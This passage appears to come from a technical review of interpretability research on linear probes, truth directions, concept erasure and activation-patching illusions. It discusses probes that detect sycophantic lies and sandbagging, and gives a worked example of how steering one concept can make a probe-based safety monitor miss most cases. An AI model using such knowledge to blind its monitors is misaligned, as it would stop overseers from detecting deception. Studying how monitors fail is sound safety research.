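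Yao and colleagues also prove that no rule for turning a probe direction into a steering vector works in every basis. Such a rule requires an inner product, a way of measuring lengths and angles. The cosine between a probe direction and a steering vector also requires an inner product.

A trained model comes with a particular set of coordinates, but how far the angles in those coordinates can be treated as facts about the model depends on where researchers measure them. For example, an attention head computes a query vector and a key vector for each token, and uses the dot products of queries and keys to set how much information it takes from each token. Suppose two keys are (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine of 0.98. If we divide the first coordinate of every key by 10 and multiply the first coordinate of every query by 10, all the dot products and the model's output stay the same, but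 the keys become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular.

KeyDiff saves memory by discarding stored tokens according to the cosines between their keys. Yao and colleagues point out that it could therefore discard different tokens in two models that compute exactly the same function. The position encodings of many current models limit which changes of basis are possible here, but they don't make the angles meaningful.

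These changes to queries and keys don't alter the residual stream, where most probes operate, so they don't rule out claims about angles there. Yao and colleagues accept that such an angle can be a fact about one trained model, but they say researchers must show that it is stable across training runs to claim anything more general.

The choice of basis also affects the result of training a probe. Most logistic regressions penalize large weights, and this penalty depends on the scale of each coordinate. Retraining a penalized probe on rescaled activations therefore gives a different classifier, not the same one expressed in new coordinates.

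### Choosing a geometry

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proposed the "causal" inner product mentioned in the first section. Their analysis covers the last layer, where, as in dual steering, the probability of a word is proportional to e^(λ·γ), where λ is the activation and γ is the word's fixed vector. Applying a matrix to all the word vectors and its inverse transpose to all the activations leaves every probability the same. Training depends only on these probabilities, so it doesn't determine which inner product to use, and researchers need some other reason to prefer one.

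Park and colleagues choose an inner product that makes the directions for two concepts perpendicular if the concepts can vary independently. Language and gender can vary independently, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of English or French and male or female. The changes from English to French and from English to Russian can't, because a word can't undergo both.

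Suppose the word vectors are (0, 0) for "king", (1, 0) for "queen", (1, 1) for "roi" and (2, 1) for "reine". Changing from male to female always adds (1, 0), and changing from English to French always adds (1, 1). The Euclidean cosine between these directions is 0.71, as if gender and language were related.

To find a better inner product, Park and colleagues assume that the language of a word picked at random from the vocabulary reveals almost nothing about its gender. This leads them to weight the dot product by the inverse of the covariance of the word vectors. For the four words, that covariance is [[0.5, 0.25], [0.25, 0.25]], and its inverse is

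M = [[4, −4], [−4, 8]]

The weighted product of the two directions is (1, 0)M(1, 1)ᵀ = 4 − 4 = 0, so they are now perpendicular.

The same matrix also gives a steering vector. Multiplying the gender direction by M gives (4, −4), which points along (1, −1). The table shows how much adding a vector to λ changes λ·γ for each word:

| Vector added to λ | "king" | "queen" | "roi" | "reine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
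| Gender direction of the words, (1, 0) | 0 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Converted steering vector, (1, −1) | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 |

The vector (1, 0) makes the words more female but also more French. The vector (1, −1) raises the odds of "queen" over "king" and of "reine" over "roi" by the same factor, and leaves the odds between "roi" and "king" unchanged. Park and colleagues prove that, in general, the vector that steers one concept has a dot product of 0 with the word direction of any concept that can vary independently of it.

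The causal inner product is not unique, however, because requiring independent concepts to be perpendicular leaves one free number for each dimension. Park and colleagues set all of these numbers to 1 and say they have no principle for choosing them.

Their approach is also hard to apply to truth. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that the statement "The earth is flat" is false, but no single token makes it so. So there is no list of word pairs like "king" and "queen" from which to compute a truth direction.

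Finding perpendicular concepts is weak evidence that the inner product reflects something the model learned. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this line of work, reports that the orthogonality appears practically everywhere, including where it shouldn't. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are already nearly perpendicular, typically with a cosine of about ±0.016. Yao and colleagues cite a similar objection, that whitening itself can make directions nearly perpendicular.

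### Separate truth directions for separate tasks

The choice of geometry matters in a dispute about whether language models represent truth in a general way. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) had models answer questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Another language model judged whether each answer was correct. The team then trained a logistic regression for each dataset to predict correctness from the activation at the end of the answer.

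In Qwen 2.5 7B, probes transferred among three general-knowledge datasets, but the biology and mathematics probes mostly worked only on their own kind of question. Most cosines between probes were below 0.5. The largest, above 0.7, was between two general-knowledge datasets whose probes transferred well. Across all pairs, the cosine correlated with how well a probe kept its performance on the other task (r = 0.59), accounting for 35% of the variation. Azizian and colleagues concluded that models have several geometries of truth that can't be reconciled.

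"Orthogonal" is too strong a description of directions with these cosines. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, whereas random directions would be almost perpendicular.

The team also trained sparse probes, using a penalty that sets most weights to zero. For most pairs of tasks, the two probes shared less than 15% of the coordinates they used. But when several coordinates carry nearly the same information, a sparse probe needs only one of them, so two probes could use different coordinates to detect the same feature.

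Tests on mixtures of tasks gave clearer evidence that transfer fails. Probes trained on six tasks did much worse on the seventh than that task's own probe. The team also used labels from the seventh task to search for the best combination of the other six tasks' probe directions, but the result also did worse than the seventh task's own probe. A more flexible classifier made of 16 small neural networks did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six tasks.

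However, training one probe on all seven tasks worked only slightly worse than training a separate probe for each, and adding up the seven separate probes worked about as well. This shows that the probes don't cancel each other out, which is compatible with either perpendicular or shared directions. Azizian and colleagues took it as evidence that the directions are nearly perpendicular, reasoning that overlapping directions would interfere with each other. But if all seven probes had the same direction, their sum would have that direction too.

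The poor transfer limits the probes' practical use. The team tried to keep probes from accepting more than 30% of wrong answers as correct on unseen tasks. With the default threshold, the probes accepted 34% on average. The most cautious method for setting the threshold reduced this to 9%, but the probes then recognized only 24% of correct answers, down from 52%.

### General truth directions

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (February 2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues reply that a general truth direction may exist even when probes fail to transfer. A probe trained on one kind of statement may find a direction that works only for that kind, even if the activations also contain a more general one. They propose that models have truth directions at many levels of generality.

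To test this, they built a collection of true and false statements of five types:

- definitional, such as how many sides a triangle has
- empirical, such as how many chromosomes humans have
- logical, such as whether A implies C if A implies B and B implies C
- fictional, such as who carried the ring to Mordor
- ethical, which asks whether an action is wrong

They also built a dataset of sycophantic lies. They asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a biography of an expert user who believed a particular answer. They counted a response as a lie if the model gave up its original answer to agree with the user, and as an honest example if it kept its original answer. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the main model, changed its answer to agree with the user only 8.5% of the time.

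In a third dataset, the user asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. True statements then violate the user's expectation, so the team labeled them as lies. The team also added the insider-trading and sandbagging tests described earlier, and a test in which a model lies while playing a role.

Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples from its own dataset. Probes trained on any of the five truth types transferred well to the other four, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies and on the dataset with inverted expectations. A probe trained on inverted expectations had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five truth types, which is worse than guessing. This makes sense if the probe had partly learned literal truth in reverse, because its training labels reversed literal truth.

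A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one, so one direction can work across domains. But this doesn't show that the model has one general representation of truth. Suppose truth in history moves the first coordinate by 4 and truth in arithmetic moves the second coordinate by 4, with independent noise of variance 1 in both. The history probe is (1, 0) and the arithmetic probe is (0, 1). Each has an AUROC of 0.998 on its own task and 0.5 on the other. The probe (1, 1) has an AUROC of 0.977 on both, although the two kinds of truth affect different coordinates. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be combinations of more specific ones.

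An erasure experiment gives better evidence of partial sharing. The team removed all the linear information that predicted one truth type, then retrained the probes. The probes for other types still worked perfectly on their own data, but now transferred to only some types. Transfer wouldn't have been so selective if the types had shared only one direction or nothing.

Much of the confusion about angles comes from measuring them with the Euclidean cosine instead of the Mahalanobis cosine. Between the probes in this study, the Mahalanobis cosine predicted AUROC on the other dataset with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the Euclidean cosine. The Euclidean cosine was near 0 for most pairs, including the definitional and empirical probes, even though the definitional probe had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements. The activations had 8,192 coordinates but varied mainly along fewer than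 100 directions. In the other directions, probe weights hardly affect the scores but still affect the Euclidean cosine, as in the example with weights of 3 and −3. The modest correlation that Azizian and colleagues found may therefore partly reflect their choice of cosine.

### Chat training and steering

Ying and colleagues also compared chat models with their base models. In the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, probes trained on other truth types detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74. In the chat versions, this fell to 0.62 and 0.59. The cosines between the sycophancy probes and the other truth probes were lower in the chat models too.

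The team suggests that chat training separates sycophantic lying from other falsehoods inside the model, which might help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The comparison shows only that the two changes occur together. In the Qwen models, the change in the cosines appeared only with a much stronger penalty on the probe weights, so part of the geometric evidence depends on how researchers train the probes.

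The general direction also did not improve answers in a steering test. To separate general from specific directions, the team repeatedly trained a probe on all domains and removed its direction from the activations. They then trained probes for each domain on what remained. These probes performed well on their own domain but close to chance on most others.

They then steered Llama-8B along both kinds of direction on 1,024 factual questions and measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These changes are small, equivalent to raising the odds of the correct answer by 5% or lowering them by 7%. Steering mostly reinforced answers that the model already favored. The direction specific to sycophancy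 lowered the difference more than the general one did.

Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction may be enough for monitoring, while steering requires a domain-specific one. The test made that result more likely, because it used factual questions and most of the domain-specific directions came from factual datasets. In addition, all the directions were probe weights, which often steer worse than the difference of means. A general direction computed as a difference of means might have steered better.

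### Why the Mahalanobis cosine predicts transfer

*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, June 2026) explains why the relationship between the Mahalanobis cosine and AUROC is nearly linear. Its four-step argument concerns how well a probe w trained on one dataset will work on a target dataset. The target data have equal numbers of positive and negative examples, a difference Δμ between the class means, and a within-class covariance Σ_W.

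1. Compute the probe's signal-to-noise ratio on the target data. This is the gap between its average scores for the two classes, divided by the standard deviation of its scores within a class: s = w·Δμ/√(wᵀΣ_W w).
2. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve, the AUROC is Φ(s/√2), the formula used earlier for the noise-cancelling probe. The AUROC depends only on s.
3. The best possible probe for the target data is Σ_W⁻¹Δμ. Its own signal-to-noise ratio, z, is the largest that any linear probe can reach. The Mahalanobis cosine between w and this best probe is (s/z)√((1 + z²/4)/(1 + s²/4)), so for a given dataset it also depends only on s.
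4. If z is very large, this simplifies to s/√(4 + s²), which is the same for every dataset.

Both quantities therefore increase with s, quickly at first and then more slowly as they approach their limits. Because they level off in a similar way, plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line. Near the middle, the line is AUROC ≈ 0.5 + 0.56 × the Mahalanobis cosine, where 0.56 is 1/√π:

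| Signal-to-noise ratio, s | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC | AUROC predicted by the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.45 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.998 | 1.00 |

The team tested the relationship on 24 datasets about truthfulness, the classification of gender in text, and standard language tasks such as sentiment and topic classification. They used half of each target dataset to train its probe and estimate the covariance, and the other half to measure AUROC. The table gives the R² with which each cosine predicted AUROC:

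| Model and data | Mahalanobis cosine | Euclidean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B, layer 33, truthfulness | 0.980 | 0.441 |
| Llama-70B, layers 20, 50 and 65, truthfulness | 0.96–0.99 | 0.42–0.63 |
| Llama-70B, layer 33, gender | 0.976 | 0.723 |
| Llama-70B, layer 33, standard language tasks | 0.936 | 0.057 |
| Llama-8B, truthfulness | 0.935 | 0.530 |
| Qwen-7B, truthfulness | 0.994 | 0.656 |

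Ignoring the covariances between coordinates and using only each coordinate's variance lowered the R² for the standard language tasks from 0.936 to 0.002.

The Euclidean R² of 0.441 for truthfulness at layer 33 is lower than the 0.56 in the February paper, although both studies use the same model and similar datasets. The Mahalanobis R² is 0.98 in both. The studies split their data differently, which changes the trained probes slightly and may explain the difference in Euclidean R².

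These high values are partly to be expected. When z is very large, the target probe separates the classes so well that its score is almost a copy of the label. The Mahalanobis cosine is then close to the correlation between the other probe's score and the label, which is s/√(4 + s²) for classes of equal size. So the Mahalanobis cosine and the AUROC both measure how well a probe's scores match the labels of the target data.

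In the experiments, z was above 20 for every dataset, although a z of about 4.4 is enough for an AUROC of 0.999. Overfitting probably inflated these estimates, because the team computed z on the same data used to train the target probes, often with fewer examples than dimensions.

### When the relationship breaks down

Ying and colleagues describe four conditions that weaken the straight-line relationship. One is using the within-class covariance instead of the covariance of all the target data. The Mahalanobis cosine then equals s/z, which doesn't level off as the AUROC does, and R² falls from 0.98 to 0.83. Another is using the difference of means instead of the trained probes, which lowers R² to 0.79. The theory requires a target probe close to the linear discriminant, as most trained probes are.

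The relationship also weakens if the classes overlap heavily. When z is small, the slope differs between datasets, and in a simulation with z from 0.1 to 2, the R² across all datasets was 0.67.

The fourth condition, unequal classes, matters most for safety monitors because harmful texts are rare. A probe with s = 2 has an AUROC of 0.92 regardless of the class sizes. When z is very large, its Mahalanobis cosine is 0.71 if half of the target texts are positive, but only 0.20 if 1% are. The equal-class formula would wrongly convert that 0.20 into an AUROC of about 0.61. In the team's simulation, mixing datasets with positive shares between 0.4% and 50% reduced R² to 0.84.

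The method also needs labeled examples from the target dataset to train the target probe, so developers can't use the Mahalanobis cosine to predict whether a monitor will work on a kind of deception for which they have no examples. If they do have labels, they can measure the other probe's AUROC directly. The cosine is more useful for explaining why a probe transferred or failed. Ying and colleagues suggest that methods that find a direction without labels could one day supply the target probe.

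The Mahalanobis cosine uses the covariance of activations at the probe's own layer and changes with every target dataset, whereas the causal inner product uses one matrix per model, computed from the word vectors at the last layer.

### Correctness directions from fifty questions

Studies that compare differences of means avoid the tilt from noise cancellation, but their angles can have other problems. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed the difference in mean activations between correct and incorrect answers to about 50 questions per task. The tasks were ARC-Challenge (science questions), high-school biology questions from MMLU (a broad exam benchmark), and TruthfulQA. In five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, most cosines between the three directions were below 0.17, and the largest was 0.31. The team concluded that models use independent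 directions for different kinds of correctness.

Sampling error could account for part of this result. For Llama-3.2-1B, the reported science direction is 8.1 times as long as the typical spread of a single coordinate between questions. With 2,048 coordinates and 50 questions, sampling error alone would produce a vector about 6.4 times as long as that spread. If the other directions were equally noisy, two independent estimates of the same direction would have a cosine of about 0.37. The measured cosines for this model were below 0.16, so sampling error probably doesn't fully explain why they are so low. It may explain more of the result for biology, because MMLU supplies only 10 to 30 questions per subject for this purpose.

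Transfer tests support the idea that the biology direction was noisy. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, choosing the answer with the highest score along the science direction was 20 percentage points more accurate on biology questions than choosing the answer the model gave the highest probability. The biology direction didn't raise accuracy. Yet the cosine between the two directions was below 0.16, which would suggest that the science direction shouldn't help with biology.

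Transfer to TruthfulQA was much weaker. The science direction raised accuracy by 5 to 13 points in three small models, while TruthfulQA's own direction raised it by 38 to 45. The angle was more informative here, because Gemma-2-2B had both the largest cosine between the two directions (0.30) and the largest gain from transfer. But three models are too few to establish a trend.

### Which comparison to make

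The right measure depends on whether a researcher wants to compare how two concepts change activations, how two probes score texts, or how steering one concept affects the other's probe. In the example with concepts on perpendicular axes, these comparisons give very different results:

| Question | Measure | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Do both concepts change activations in the same direction? | Cosine between the two differences of means | 0 |
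| Do the two probes give similar scores? | Mahalanobis cosine | −0.98 on concept B's texts |
| How does steering concept A change probe B's score? | w_B·v_A, where v_A is the steering vector for A | −1.8 |

The Mahalanobis cosine and w_B·v_A are the same in every basis, but the cosine between the differences of means depends on the basis. Whitening the activations using Σ_W would change it from 0 to −0.9. However, if two differences of means lie on the same line in one basis, they do so in every basis, so evidence that two concepts share a pattern direction is more robust than evidence that their directions are perpendicular. This matters for the claims, examined in a later section, that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions.

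Anyone who steers a model while a probe monitors it can use the product w_B·v_A to predict how the steering will change the probe's score. Suppose the monitor for concept B uses w_B = (−0.9, 1) and raises an alarm when the score is above 1. Texts with concept B score 2 on average, and the monitor catches about 99% of them. Steering concept A by (2, 0) lowers every score by 1.8, so the average falls to 0.2 and the monitor catches only about 3%. The steering doesn't move activations along concept B's axis, so the monitor would fail even though concept B was still present.

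## How can one tell whether the model uses the direction a probe reads?

A probe shows that a model's activations contain information about a concept, but the model may not use that information. To find out, researchers change the activations and observe the output. Steering tests whether moving the activations along a direction is enough to change the output, and ablation tests whether the output depends on the activations' component along that direction. Both tests can mislead, because ablating a probe direction can leave most of the information about the concept in place, and steering can change the output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

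### Presence and use

A probe can read a concept equally well from a coordinate that later layers use and from a copy that they ignore, but changing the copy has no effect on the output. Each test therefore supports a different conclusion:

| Test | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | The activations contain information about the concept | Whether any later layer uses it |
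| Steering | A push along the direction is enough to change the output | Whether activations normally change that way |
| Ablation | The output depends on something along the direction | Whether that something is the concept |

A probe's high accuracy can be misleading if the probe has merely memorized its training examples. Hewitt and Liang introduced a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In part-of-speech tagging, the real task is to label "dog" as a noun and "eat" as a verb. The control task gives each distinct word a random label that stays the same throughout the text, so there is no grammatical pattern to find. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task, so a probe that scores 97% and 70% has a selectivity of 27 points. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective at part-of-speech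 tagging than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) used a similar control, shuffling the labels of whole sequences. On a parity task, the control probes stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the 50% baseline, while the real probes were right at least 99.97% of the time.

Selectivity can be harder to interpret than this. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probing method scored 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task, although other tests had suggested it was the most selective method. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't help with random labels. They plausibly can, because an activation often identifies the word, and the word determines the label.

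High selectivity also doesn't rule out shortcuts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. But if a probe trained to detect harmful prompts had only learned to recognize questions, it would still be far more accurate than its control, because activations encode whether a prompt is a question.

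### What ablating a probe leaves behind

In the worked example of noise cancellation, the concept moves activations by Δμ = (2, 0), while the best probe points along w = (1, −0.9). The squared length of w is 1.81, so ablating the probe direction changes the difference between the classes to

(2, 0) − (2/1.81) × (1, −0.9) ≈ (0.90, 0.99)

Ablating Δμ instead sets the first coordinate to 0 in every activation, which removes the difference of means:

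| Ablated direction | Remaining class difference | Original probe's AUROC | Best new probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0) | 0.9994 | 0.9994 |
| Probe, (1, −0.9) | (0.90, 0.99) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Difference of means, (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The probe ablation leaves 45% of the shift along Δμ, and a new probe can still detect it. The original probe now gives every text the same score, so using it alone to check the ablation would wrongly suggest that the concept is gone. In general, the share that remains is 1 − cos², where cos is the cosine between the probe direction and Δμ. For the cosines that Sadeghi and Becker measured, 0.25 to 0.46, that share would be 79% to 94%.

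Ablating a probe's direction could leave a model's behavior almost unchanged even if the concept controls that behavior, so a null result does not show that the concept is unused. *Refit the Probe* states in its subtitle that single-direction ablation is not a necessity test. Training a new probe on the ablated activations would show what information about the concept remains.

Ablating Δμ has the opposite weakness, because it also removes everything else the first coordinate carried. If later layers also used that coordinate for something unrelated, the output could change because of that unrelated use. Ablating a random direction for comparison helps only a little, since activations usually vary much less along a random direction than along Δμ.

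### From amnesic probing to LEACE

Elazar and colleagues made removing a property a general test of whether a model uses it in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They removed properties such as part of speech from the activations of BERT, an early language model trained to fill in missing words, and measured how much its predictions changed. They found that high probe accuracy for a property did not mean that the model used it for prediction.

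The removal method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier, ablates its direction, and repeats both steps on what remains. The repeated rounds remove the class difference left after the first ablation, but they can also remove a lot of other information. In the worked example, the second round would ablate the only remaining direction, leaving nothing of the activation.

*LEACE* (2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure, a method that needs no repeated training. It relies on a theorem that no linear predictor can have a lower average loss than a constant guess if and only if all the classes have the same mean activation. This holds for any convex loss function, including the one that logistic regression minimizes. With a convex loss, replacing every prediction in a class with that class's average prediction can't increase the average loss. If the class means are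 equal, a linear predictor has the same average prediction for every class, so its loss can't be lower than that of the best constant guess.

Many edits make the class means equal. LEACE finds the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance. For a yes-or-no concept, its formula simplifies to

h′ = h − [w·(h − μ)/(w·Δμ)] Δμ

where μ is the mean of all activations and w is the linear discriminant. LEACE thus reads the concept with the probe direction and subtracts along the pattern direction. In the example, with equal classes, μ = (1, 0). An activation of (1.5, 1.4) becomes (2.26, 1.4), and one of (0.5, −1.4) becomes (−0.26, −1.4). The original probe now gives both a score of 1, which was its threshold.

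LEACE preserves the part of the first coordinate that is predictable from the second, which is noise unrelated to the concept. Its average squared change is 1.19, compared with 2 for replacing the first coordinate with its overall mean. The same edit is the smallest under every inner product, so LEACE doesn't depend on the choice of inner product that makes angles between directions hard to interpret.

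### How the removal method changes the answer

*LEACE* repeats the amnesic probing experiment on BERT with 18 part-of-speech labels. Twenty rounds of iterative nullspace projection removed 360 dimensions, yet classifiers could still predict the labels better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Iterative projection damaged BERT's predictions most at layer 6, while the damage from LEACE was mild until layer 8 and greatest at layer 11. Probes for part of speech work best at earlier layers, so probe accuracy was a poor guide to where removing the information did the most damage.

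Erasing a concept at one layer may not be enough, because later layers can receive it from other tokens or compute it again. Concept scrubbing therefore applies LEACE at every layer. It fits an eraser to the first layer's activations, passes the erased activations to the next layer, and fits a new eraser there, continuing through the model. In LLaMA-7B, scrubbing part of speech raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. This is good evidence that the model relies on part-of-speech information.

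The size of the effect is less certain. A similar method that doesn't adjust for correlations between coordinates, much like ablating Δμ, raised the loss to 3.24. *LEACE* attributes the extra loss to damage to other features. LEACE may also damage other features somewhat, because erasing part of speech removes some information about any feature correlated with it.

### What LEACE can leave behind

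Two classes can have equal means but different distributions. Suppose a coordinate is always 0 when the concept is absent, and is −1 or 1 equally often when it is present. Both class means are 0, so LEACE changes nothing, but squaring the coordinate separates the classes perfectly. Later layers can compute such nonlinear functions, so a null result after LEACE does not prove that the model ignores the concept. *LEACE* conjectures that blocking every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information is intractable in general.

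Some linear scores can also remain useful. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can have an AUROC above 0.5 even when its average is the same for texts with and without the concept. For example, suppose texts without the concept always score 0, while texts with it score 1 three times out of four and −3 otherwise. Both averages are 0, but the AUROC is 0.75. A safety team that wants to know whether a monitor could still detect an erased concept should test that directly.

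Two classes can also have equal means overall but different means within groups. If harm shifts the activations of questions by +2 along some direction and those of instructions by −2, the shifts cancel in a balanced dataset. LEACE would again change nothing, although a probe trained only on questions would detect harm in them. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes erasure across the whole dataset from erasure within each group.

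An experiment on biographies suggests that this can matter in practice. *LEACE* erased gender from BERT's final activations and then predicted each person's profession. The gap between men and women in how often the classifier correctly identified their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the erased activations raised the gap to 0.158. This gap compares men and women within each profession, whereas LEACE equalized their mean activations only over the whole dataset.

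### Steering through an unused pathway

Steering along a direction can change the output as expected even when the model does not use that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed how this can happen in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). They used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. For example, researchers can store a component's activation for "The Eiffel Tower is in" and insert it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model then answers "Paris", that component contributes to recalling the location. Subspace patching copies only the part of the activation along a chosen direction, so it steers the model along that direction by an amount that the other run determines.

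The illusion can arise when patching along the sum of two directions. Activations vary along the first, called the disconnected direction, but later layers don't use it. The second, called the dormant direction, can affect the output, but activations normally don't vary along it. Patching along the sum uses the variation in the disconnected direction to push the activation along the dormant one.

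Their toy network computes three hidden values from an input x, (x, 0, x), and outputs 2 times the second value plus the third. The output therefore equals x. The first value is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. The table shows what happens when patches from a run with input 5 change a run with input 1:

| Run | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1, no patch | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
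| Patch along the third value | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Patch along (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Both patches make the network behave as if the input were 5. The patch along (1, 1, 0) does so by changing the second value, which is always 0 in normal runs.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the illusion in GPT-2 Small. In the task, a sentence begins with Mary and John going to a store and breaks off just as John gives some milk to someone, and the model has to supply the name "Mary". Earlier research had traced how the model tracks which name comes first, and had found no significant contribution from the feed-forward block in layer 8. To find a direction for name order in that block, the team used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction to have the desired effect when patched. They measured the percentage by which each patch reduced the gap between the model's scores for the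 right and wrong names. At 100%, the two names score equally on average, and above that the wrong name scores higher.

| Patch | Reduction in preference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0% |
| Trained direction in that block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
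| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the direction in the feed-forward block had a large effect, although patching the whole block had almost none. Removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated most of the effect. Such blocks have many disconnected dimensions in which the illusion can arise. This one computes 3,072 internal values but outputs only 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual-stream direction faithful to the model's computation and argue that patching the residual stream is less prone to the illusion. Their argument is reassuring for most probe research, but it doesn't guarantee that the illusion is absent.

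### The dispute over the illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, including several developers of distributed alignment search, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They say that these findings are facts about distributed representations and shouldn't count as illusions. Activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore, so even a faithful direction can have a disconnected part.

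They support this with the toy network's third value, which Makelov and colleagues consider faithful. Removing the disconnected part of its direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching along this vector gives an output of only 1.8, so a good direction fails the test for illusions.

That result depends on the vector's length, which is only 0.45. Patching normally uses a unit vector, and when this one is rescaled to length 1, the output is 5 and the third value passes. But (1, 1, 0) also passes, because only one direction in this network affects the output and both vectors reduce to it, so the toy network can't show whether the test works. The test is more informative in GPT-2's feed-forward block, where up to 768 dimensions affect the output.

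Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the roles in the toy network are artificial, because rotating its hidden values can make the "illusory" direction the faithful one. They argue that a similar change of basis in GPT-2 would have to mix separate components of the model.

Wu and colleagues also criticize the experiments. They regard changing 4.2% of the answers as a failure to find any relevant structure, because GPT-2 gets more than 90% of these sentences right. They also warn that a relative measure can exaggerate small effects. If the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, for instance, the preference halves but the behavior hardly changes. In GPT-2, however, the typical odds in favor of the right name were about 33 to 1, so a 46.7% reduction in the log odds would lower the odds to about 6 to 1, which is a real effect even if it rarely changes the answer.

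The objection to Makelov and colleagues' second experiment, on recalling facts, is stronger. They trained a separate direction on each pair of facts and tested it on that same pair, so each direction may only make the model produce one particular answer.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) propose comparing the effect of a learned direction with the effect of patching the whole activation, since patching the whole activation involves no training. They prove that for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If one part has a larger effect than the whole, the rest must have the opposite effect. In GPT-2, the learned direction had an effect of 46.7% and the whole feed-forward block had an effect of −8%, so by this reasoning the rest of the block contributed about −55%.

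When a direction changes the prediction more than replacing the entire input does, the reason is often how researchers trained the direction. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained to make the desired word more likely changed the prediction three times as much as replacing the entire input. Training the direction to match the network's normal effect instead removed most of this excess across 14 models. Probes and differences of means don't have this bias, because they aren't fitted to the model's output.

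The comparison isn't always reliable. It would miss the illusion in the toy network, because patching all three hidden values there has the same effect as patching along (1, 1, 0). It would also flag the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 as an illusion, because patching it had a larger effect than patching the whole residual stream, although Makelov and colleagues had other evidence that the direction was faithful.

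### Many steering vectors with the same effect

A different problem is that several vectors may steer a model in the same way. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behavior alone can't identify which direction represents a concept. For a small push αv, the change in the output is approximately αJv, where J is the matrix of the output's sensitivities to each activation coordinate. If Jv₀ = 0, adding v₀ to the steering vector makes no difference:

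J(v + v₀) = Jv

If later layers respond only to the first of two coordinates, steering with (2, 0) has the same effect as steering with (2, 5) or any other vector whose first coordinate is 2, so infinitely many steering vectors are equivalent.

The proof requires a nonzero v₀ that doesn't affect the output, and one may not exist. A language model has far more possible output tokens than activation coordinates, so every coordinate can affect some output. J also differs between prompts. If the output depends on the first coordinate for one prompt and on the second for another, each prompt has a direction that doesn't affect its output, but every direction affects the output for at least one of the two prompts. The result also holds only for the linear approximation.

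Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They computed each steering vector as a difference of means from 50 pairs of prompts. They added random perpendicular vectors and used classifiers to rate the trait in the outputs. The ratings differed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. Effects below 0.2 are usually considered negligible.

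They also compared the difference of means with the first principal component of the activations, the direction of greatest variance. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the ratings of the steered texts differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. Such small differences are strong evidence of equivalence only if steering itself changes the ratings a lot. The comparison was between steered texts, not with unsteered texts, so two vectors that both had little effect would also produce similar ratings.

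The perpendicular vectors changed the models' outputs, but in ways that the trait classifiers didn't detect. When they had the same length as the steering vector, they changed Qwen's logits (its raw output scores) by 85% to 105% as much as steering did, and Llama's by 54% to 84%.

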